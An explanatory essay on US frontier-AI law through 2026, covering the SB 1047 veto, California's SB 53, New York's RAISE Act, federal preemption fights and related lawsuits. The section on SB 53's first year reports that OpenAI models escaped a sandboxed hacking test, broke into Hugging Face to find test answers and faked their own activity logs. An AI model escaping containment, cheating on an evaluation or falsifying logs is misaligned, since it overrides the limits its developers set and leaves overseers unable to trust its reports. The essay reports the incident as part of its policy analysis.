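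### Size and cost as measures of danger

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computation to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security."

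A model can be powerful, and possibly dangerous, without meeting SB 1047's thresholds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, was well below the compute threshold. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the computing for its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models on many tests, had cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. The bill would have covered neither model. A small model trained on genetic data might also be more useful to someone designing a virus than a much larger chatbot.

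Size can still be a useful measure. Among general-purpose models, computation is linked to test scores, and SB 1047 used it only to determine which developers had to check their models for dangers. Above the threshold, a developer's duties depended on what the model could do and how risky it was. Newsom suggested evaluating a system's "actual risks" regardless of size. Without a size threshold, however, thousands of startups and university laboratories would have to run the tests that reveal those risks, and these were the groups that opponents of the bill wanted to protect.

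Newsom's message also left out the bill's procedure for updating the threshold. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute figures every year, considering how much computation had been used to train models that later proved dangerous. This answers only part of his complaint, because the agency could have adjusted the $100 million condition only for inflation. A model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold. His objection is therefore much stronger against the cost condition than against the compute threshold.

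An amendment could have fixed that, for instance by letting the agency add specialized models that testing showed to have dangerous capabilities. The veto instead left both large and small models without binding state rules. According to his office, Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted his bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, since a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and catch a harmless large one. But Newsom did not say how he would widen the law to cover the former while narrowing it to exclude the latter.

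Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Those criteria suit a law like Colorado's, which dealt with decisions about jobs and loans, but they work poorly for catastrophic risk. A person seeking help with a pathogen might use the same general chatbot that other people use to write emails, and nothing about the setting would mark it as high-risk. SB 1047 attached its duties to the model because the same model can be used for both purposes.

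Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science," although his message cited no measurements. In his line-by-line critique, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the safeguards mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Those requirements need little scientific proof to justify them, but his description plays down the bill's duty of care, which allowed the attorney general to argue that the policy itself was inadequate. The lack of settled science is a better argument against that duty than against publication, reporting or whistleblower protection.

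After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to help design new guardrails. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### Whether the matter belonged to Congress

Many opponents said the federal government should write the rules. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach to avoid fragmented regulation, and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Lofgren and Eshoo added that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries over AI. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, so they did not oppose state regulation in general.

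There is a good case for leaving frontier AI regulation to Congress. A dangerous model can reach every state through the internet, and state agencies have less access than federal ones to classified information about weapons. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so its legislature would in practice have been setting policy for people who could not vote there. Newsom nevertheless rejected the argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

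SB 1047 also would not have prevented Congress from setting a national standard later. By its own terms, the bill would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that did so. The bill might have created a temporary patchwork if other states had written different rules, but in 2024 the alternative to a state law on catastrophic risk was no binding law.

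The opponents' case therefore depended on Congress acting soon. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance." Writing for Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, Sunny Gandhi had already argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that members of Congress were gridlocked on AI. Later events supported Gandhi's view, since the next administration revoked Biden's executive order and Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in the two years after the veto.

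Another worry was that companies would leave California. In an August 7 letter to Wiener from the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state, as Meta had withheld some from Europe. Withholding models was a real possibility, but a company that moved to Texas and kept selling in California might still have had to comply, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

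The veto renewed pressure on Congress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to the members who had asked for the veto, urging them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Lofgren and Eshoo had praised the bill's whistleblower protections, public reporting and plan for CalCompute. Peters put his name to the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, 23 months after signing the letter to Newsom.

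## The state laws that passed: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but neither includes SB 1047's duty of care.

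### From liability to transparency

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

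*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that motivates this approach. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may face serious harm. A disclosure law is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence that later laws need. The idea suited Newsom, who had asked for rules based on evidence. Cuéllar co-wrote the review, so it is partly an insider's account.

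Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and the public computing cluster CalCompute. On July 9 he added the disclosure rules, which drew on the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, while SB 53 requires them to publish a plan, describe it honestly and follow it. Courts can judge compliance with SB 53 more easily, but a company that faithfully follows a poor plan does not violate the law. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence, perhaps using the company's published plan as evidence.

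### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, it has no cost condition. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts startups from these duties, along with laboratories that have raised billions from investors but have little revenue so far.

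A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
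- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrower than SB 1047's on cyberattacks. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to address ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law prescribes very little of the framework's content. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not expressly require it to hire an assessor. The developer can also change the framework, as long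 as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical report that companies often publish with a model. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

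Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report a stolen model before it hurts someone, which is when a warning would be most useful. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

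SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection is real for safety staff, and other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law may have little protection. SB 1047 would have covered both that engineer and contractors.

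The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law sets no fine if they fail to.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services allow developers to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reports instead of the state's rules, if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. This option does not cover frameworks or transparency reports. Like SB 1047, the law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

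### Why companies accepted SB 53

Anthropic, which had only cautiously supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Meta had opposed SB 1047, but its spokesperson called SB 53 "a step in that direction," meaning toward balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. But OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

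The change came partly because the law required little that the leading companies had not already promised. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and write safety protocols, and Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning those commitments into law to "establish a level playing field." Companies that already pay for testing benefit if their rivals have to pay for it too.

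The new law also dropped the parts of SB 1047 that carried the most legal risk, including the duty of care, which would have been a heavy burden on Meta because of its open models. Under SB 53, Meta mainly has to explain how it manages the risk and then do what it said. The maximum fine for a first violation is also lower, at a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million training run.

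Lobbying helped produce these terms. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after pressure from the industry, and that it passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. The companies that accepted SB 53 therefore may not have changed their minds about SB 1047. Anthropic said it still preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them.

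### New York's stronger bill and its rewrite

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Its 13 Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation. This partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small models.

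Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it, according to her approval memo (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). New York governors often use this procedure, called a chapter amendment. The state Senate passed the rewrite 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. Democrats held about two-thirds of the chamber's 63 seats, so most Republicans must have voted for it. Hochul signed the rewrite on March 27.

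The rewrite replaced the whole text and copied most of its definitions almost word for word from SB 53. According to Government Technology, Hochul said the two states now had "a unified benchmark."

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
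| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights reportable before anyone is hurt | No | Yes, if it shows an increased risk | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
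| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes |

New York remains stricter mainly in how closely the state can supervise companies. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts, a rule that the FRONTIER Act would copy at the federal level. It must also pay a share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which administers the law. If developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, they must send New York a copy, which California does not require.

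That office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. Its California counterpart has no general rulemaking power, which may become the most important difference between the two laws. New York's law is more lenient in other respects. It has no special whistleblower provisions and exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

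### The first year

The first big test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the hacking test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

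At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic. The law also has an exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception. KQED said this covered OpenAI's evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The nonprofit METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The wording of the law did not settle whether a report was required, and the state could reasonably have concluded that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

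Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because that bill required a report when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act had similar wording when Hochul signed it, but the amended version uses SB 53's definition. If New York had read that definition as California did, the RAISE Act's shorter deadline would have made no difference.

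Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated." The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The legislature would have to amend the law to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell how many incidents companies have reported. California exempts the reports from public records requests and does not have to start producing anonymized summaries until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

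OpenAI published its framework under the law in May 2026 and promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released several models since May, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing risk tiers for them. The company said it was confident it had complied and pointed to evaluations under an older internal framework. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

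The allegation is plausible under the text of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish summaries of the assessments they make under them. A court might still accept the older evaluations as a substitute for assessing some of the tiers. But they are a poor substitute for assessing loss of control if, as the Midas Project contends, OpenAI did not cover it in those evaluations.

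Even if the state won such a case, it would only be holding OpenAI to rules that OpenAI wrote. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the group's founder. Verification was supposed to make up for this, but the law does not require an audit or tell any official to test a model. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. They agreed to look at just 18 days of activity and not to judge the company's safeguards, Mission Local reported. Ziosi and colleagues, who favor the law, also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

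In August, OpenAI asked California to go further by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to tighten their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited an expert who said the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for such measures. Even so, the proposal addresses the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. His office had earlier planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

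New York has had nothing to enforce yet. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI office in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for large developers on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Companies have until January 1, 2027, to register.

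## The attempts to bar state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the House passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. If Congress had kept it, California and New York probably could not have enforced either of these laws until 2035. After the Senate removed it, Republican leaders in Congress tried to put a ban on state AI laws in the annual defense bill. President Trump then issued an executive order against such laws and asked Congress for new legislation. None of this had produced a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

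### The ten-year ban and the broadband money

House Republicans put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package that passed the House 215 to 214. Members voted on the package as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of how many wanted the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. She warned that she would vote no next time if the Senate left it in, according to Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

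The ban would have covered far more than frontier models. Tene noted in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were already in force.

Senate Republicans were using the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Under its rules, senators can object to any provision that has only an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, so they could have objected to a plain ban on state laws. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His text offered $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. A state that wanted a share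 would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

On paper, any state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Split evenly, $500 million is $10 million a state, which would hardly have changed policy in California. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could also endanger the states' shares of the program's original $42 billion. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans also worried about losing popular internet grants. The threat would have been most serious in rural states, many of which elect Republicans.

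The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Most Republican governors opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led their letter to Congress, PBS reported.

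### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Cruz's text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy. She also had to consider Tennessee's musicians. In 2024 the state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices.

In the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a state law would lose the exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have made that claim about almost any law written to restrict AI, and the courts might have taken years to settle which laws survived. Cantwell said the compromise did nothing to protect children or consumers. Blackburn abandoned it on Monday,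 June 30, saying that it could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives."

She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey (a Massachusetts Democrat) and Susan Collins (a Maine Republican) in offering an amendment to remove the ban. It passed 99 to 1 early the next morning, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment.

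The 99 votes are a poor measure of how many senators opposed the ban, because once the compromise had collapsed and the ban was sure to lose, its remaining supporters gained nothing by defending it on the record. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats and were united against the ban, so the amendment needed only four Republican votes. The Markup (2025) described the Republican opposition as a "small rebellion" that was still large enough. The vote does show that the ban's backers could not hold a Republican majority together, even with the support of the White House's technology advisers and the largest companies.

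The senators who actually opposed the ban had various reasons. Cantwell said Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws," and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). Republican dissenters also talked about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, and some thought their own states already had good AI laws. Blackburn was also concerned about artists, and she shared the distrust of technology companies that Josh Hawley had shown in his hearings.

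Few of these reasons concern catastrophic risk. At the time, neither California nor New York had a frontier AI law. New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener had not added the disclosure rules to SB 53. Greene, who sat in the House and had no vote on the amendment, came closer to the subject than most. She had warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, and after the vote she wrote that "humans are safe for now."

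### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republicans were again looking for votes to bar state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding a ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do it. The defense bill was attractive because it is hard to vote down, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. The summer's ban had failed under a procedure that required no Democratic votes. According to Weaver and Cease, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban and stressed the risks to children. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final defense bill in early December.

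Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one told them to put pressure on the states by other means. Its text, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set out several:

- The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
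- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to BEAD money left over after the networks are built, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states that enforced such laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.
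- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The FCC item is the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which a federal disclosure standard would also cover. The FCC's power to set such a standard is doubtful because its statutes deal with communications networks. The FTC's theory hardly applies to these laws, because they require companies to publish information about a model and do not regulate its answers.

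The order makes exceptions for child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the White House can add more, but the list does not include catastrophic risk. The exceptions limit only the legislation that the White House was to recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

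The attorney general set up the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. It is separate from the task force on AI misuse that the department created in November, which Dille (2026) described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The law firm Baker Botts said that the January group changes nothing until the Commerce Department refers a law to it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The order does not strictly require the referral, but the injunction is necessary.

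The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11. It had still not appeared when the Justice Department entered its first case against a state AI law in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay mattered because the order's BEAD penalty applies to states named on the list, and its deadline for the FCC runs from the day the list is published.

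The FTC also acted late, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right about a policy statement, which explains how an agency interprets its statute but does not bind courts.

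Despite federal attempts to bar state AI laws, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored Illinois's frontier bill, said of Trump's threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Her bill passed almost unanimously.

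### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendation that the order had called for. In this framework, the White House urged Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", preempt state laws that did not fit it, and pass laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

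The requests for new protections were partly a way to win votes, because a ban alone had failed twice and child safety was among the main reasons Republicans had given for opposing it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that by June the White House and members of Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety. They had not agreed on a text. That month a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that combined duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

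In a year, the proposed bar on state AI laws had shrunk from ten years to three, and the proposal had gained some federal duties. The draft still drew what the Associated Press called "withering criticism" from important members of both parties.

### The case for one national rule

Developers sell the same frontier model nationwide and can't easily train a separate one for each state. The strictest state's rules on how to build or test a model therefore apply in practice to the whole country. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation. The executive order also describes this burden and adds that it is heaviest for startups.

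State AI laws also face a constitutional objection. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the question because it invests in AI companies, argues that some state AI proposals would violate this rule because they impose costs on other states that far exceed the benefits at home and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. The firm concedes that the Supreme Court recently narrowed the doctrine. In 2023 the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers outside California.

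Trump's main argument is competition with China. He says it is too risky to let states complicate the rules for such an important industry. If the American lead is short, even a modest delay to each new model could matter, and delays could add up if several states each required their own review.

These arguments are much stronger against 1,000 assorted AI bills than against the frontier laws that states have enacted. A company can satisfy both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline by meeting the shorter one. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, not to startups. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, which limits how much either could slow American companies in the race with China.

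The case for barring state AI laws would become stronger if the states' requirements diverged. Illinois has added an independent audit, and New York's new office can write further rules. A developer can satisfy two states' deadlines by meeting the earlier one. But if one state forbade the release of a model that another state's auditor had approved, the developer would have to withhold the model from the first state or, more likely, from the whole country. People in the other 49 states would have had no vote on that decision.

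### The case against a ban

When Congress preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place, but the 2025 ban included none. No federal law requires developers to manage catastrophic risk, so the ban would have left that risk to the companies' own promises and any older laws that applied. PBS reported that state and local lawmakers and AI safety advocates called the ban a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability.

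Ten years is also a long time in AI. A ten-year ban passed in 2015 would have covered the development of large language models from the first experimental ones to systems used by hundreds of millions of people. If the proposed ban had become law, Congress could have repealed it at any point, but repeal takes the same votes as any other law, and Congress had not passed a frontier bill since Blumenthal and Hawley published their outline in 2023.

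Granting preemption first would also weaken Congress's bargaining position with AI companies, which want a federal law largely because state laws are multiplying. Once they had preemption, they would have little reason to accept federal duties. Before SB 53 there was no state frontier law, and Congress still did not act, although opponents of SB 1047 had promised that Washington would soon deal with the matter. This record counts against a reply that supporters of the ban might make, that state laws take the pressure off Congress and it would act sooner if states could not.

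All of this counts much more against a ban that puts no federal rules in place of state laws than against a law that replaces state duties with federal ones of similar strength. Senator Blackburn, who did most to defeat the ban, seems to have held this view all along. When she abandoned the compromise, she said that states had to stay free to protect people until Congress passed protections of its own. In December 2025 she outlined a bill that would preempt some state laws and give AI companies new federal duties, including a duty of care.

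On this view, the main dispute is over what Congress offers in exchange and whether its standard is a floor or a ceiling. Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, called in November 2026 for a floor that would let more protective state laws stand, although the bill as introduced would bar new state duties in three areas. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, has argued throughout that the president cannot settle the question by order, and his case on that point is very strong. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but the president has to find an existing statute that does so or persuade a court that the state law is unconstitutional.

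### Lawsuits over state AI laws

The prominent court challenges have concerned state laws on bias, training data and fake nude images. They matter for frontier laws mainly as previews.

The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that the executive order singles out, and the department joined the suit on April 24. The department's complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause and alleged that the law compelled companies to discriminate by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg. That argument has no obvious use against a law on catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced its law on May 14, before any court had ruled, with a milder one based on notices to consumers.

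The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no indication of going to court to challenge a state's AI law under the order. This seems to conflict with the Colorado case, but the explanation may be that the department joined an existing lawsuit and did not mention the task force when it announced the move.

In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

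The case with the most bearing on SB 53 is another xAI suit, against California's AB 2013. Since January 2026 that law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by forcing it to give up trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the suit worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. The trial court denied a preliminary injunction (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). In August 2026 the parties were still filing briefs in the appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

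SB 53 also requires companies to publish information, so a broad First Amendment win for xAI would endanger it. The trade-secrets claim is less of a threat, since SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. SB 53 may be more vulnerable on free speech than the law xAI is challenging, because a frontier AI framework contains a company's judgments about how dangerous its models are, while a list of data sources is mostly fact. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, argues in the xAI case that courts should be more lenient with laws that require companies to disclose accurate information about commercial products. The test results and incident reports that SB 53 requires would fit that description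 better than the frameworks.

On November 15, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

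## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on federal testing

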